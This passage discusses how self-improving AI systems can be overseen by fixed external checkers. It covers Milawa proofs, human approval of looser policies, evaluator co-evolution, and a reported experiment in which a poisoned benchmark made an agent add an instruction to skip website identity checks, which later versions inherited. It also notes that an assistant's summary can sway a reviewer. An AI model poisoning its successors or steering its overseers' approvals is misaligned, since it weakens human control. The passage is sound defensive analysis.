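As long as a checker outside the system stays fixed, the system does not have to trust its own proofs. The operator trusts the checker because people have inspected it or verified it with another tool. But checkers need updates too, and then someone has to decide whether to trust the new one.

Milawa's method works for some of these updates. If the invoice company wants a faster runtime, the old checker can approve it given a proof that the new runtime permits nothing the old one would block. This can't work for the record-editing tool, because the new runtime has to permit an action the old one blocked. Someone outside the system has to approve that change, as Soni's rule about looser policies requires.

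Moser and colleagues note that their impossibility theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always finishes with an answer. This does not show that people make good decisions. If a reviewer sees only the assistant's summary of an update, the assistant still strongly influences the approval.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) deliberately changes the evaluators, improving them alongside the agents they score, but keeps the search objective fixed within each stage. The resulting agents beat a baseline on two coding benchmarks, and the method also helps with tasks such as writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can directly score. But a higher score in a later stage may reflect a new objective, so an operator would also need a test that stays the same to check whether a declared ability has survived.

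A faulty test can keep affecting a system after the test is fixed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Tasks in a poisoned benchmark led it to add an instruction to skip the checks that confirm a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An operator who repairs a faulty test should therefore also re-examine every update that passed it.

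A fixed checker thus moves the logical problem to whoever updates the checker. It is still useful because it can be much smaller than the system it checks and can change less often. People can read Milawa's 1,700 lines in a way that they can't read a language model's weights. The invoice company should deny the assistant write access to the runtime, the permission list and the test invoices, and require a person to approve any change that makes the checker more permissive.
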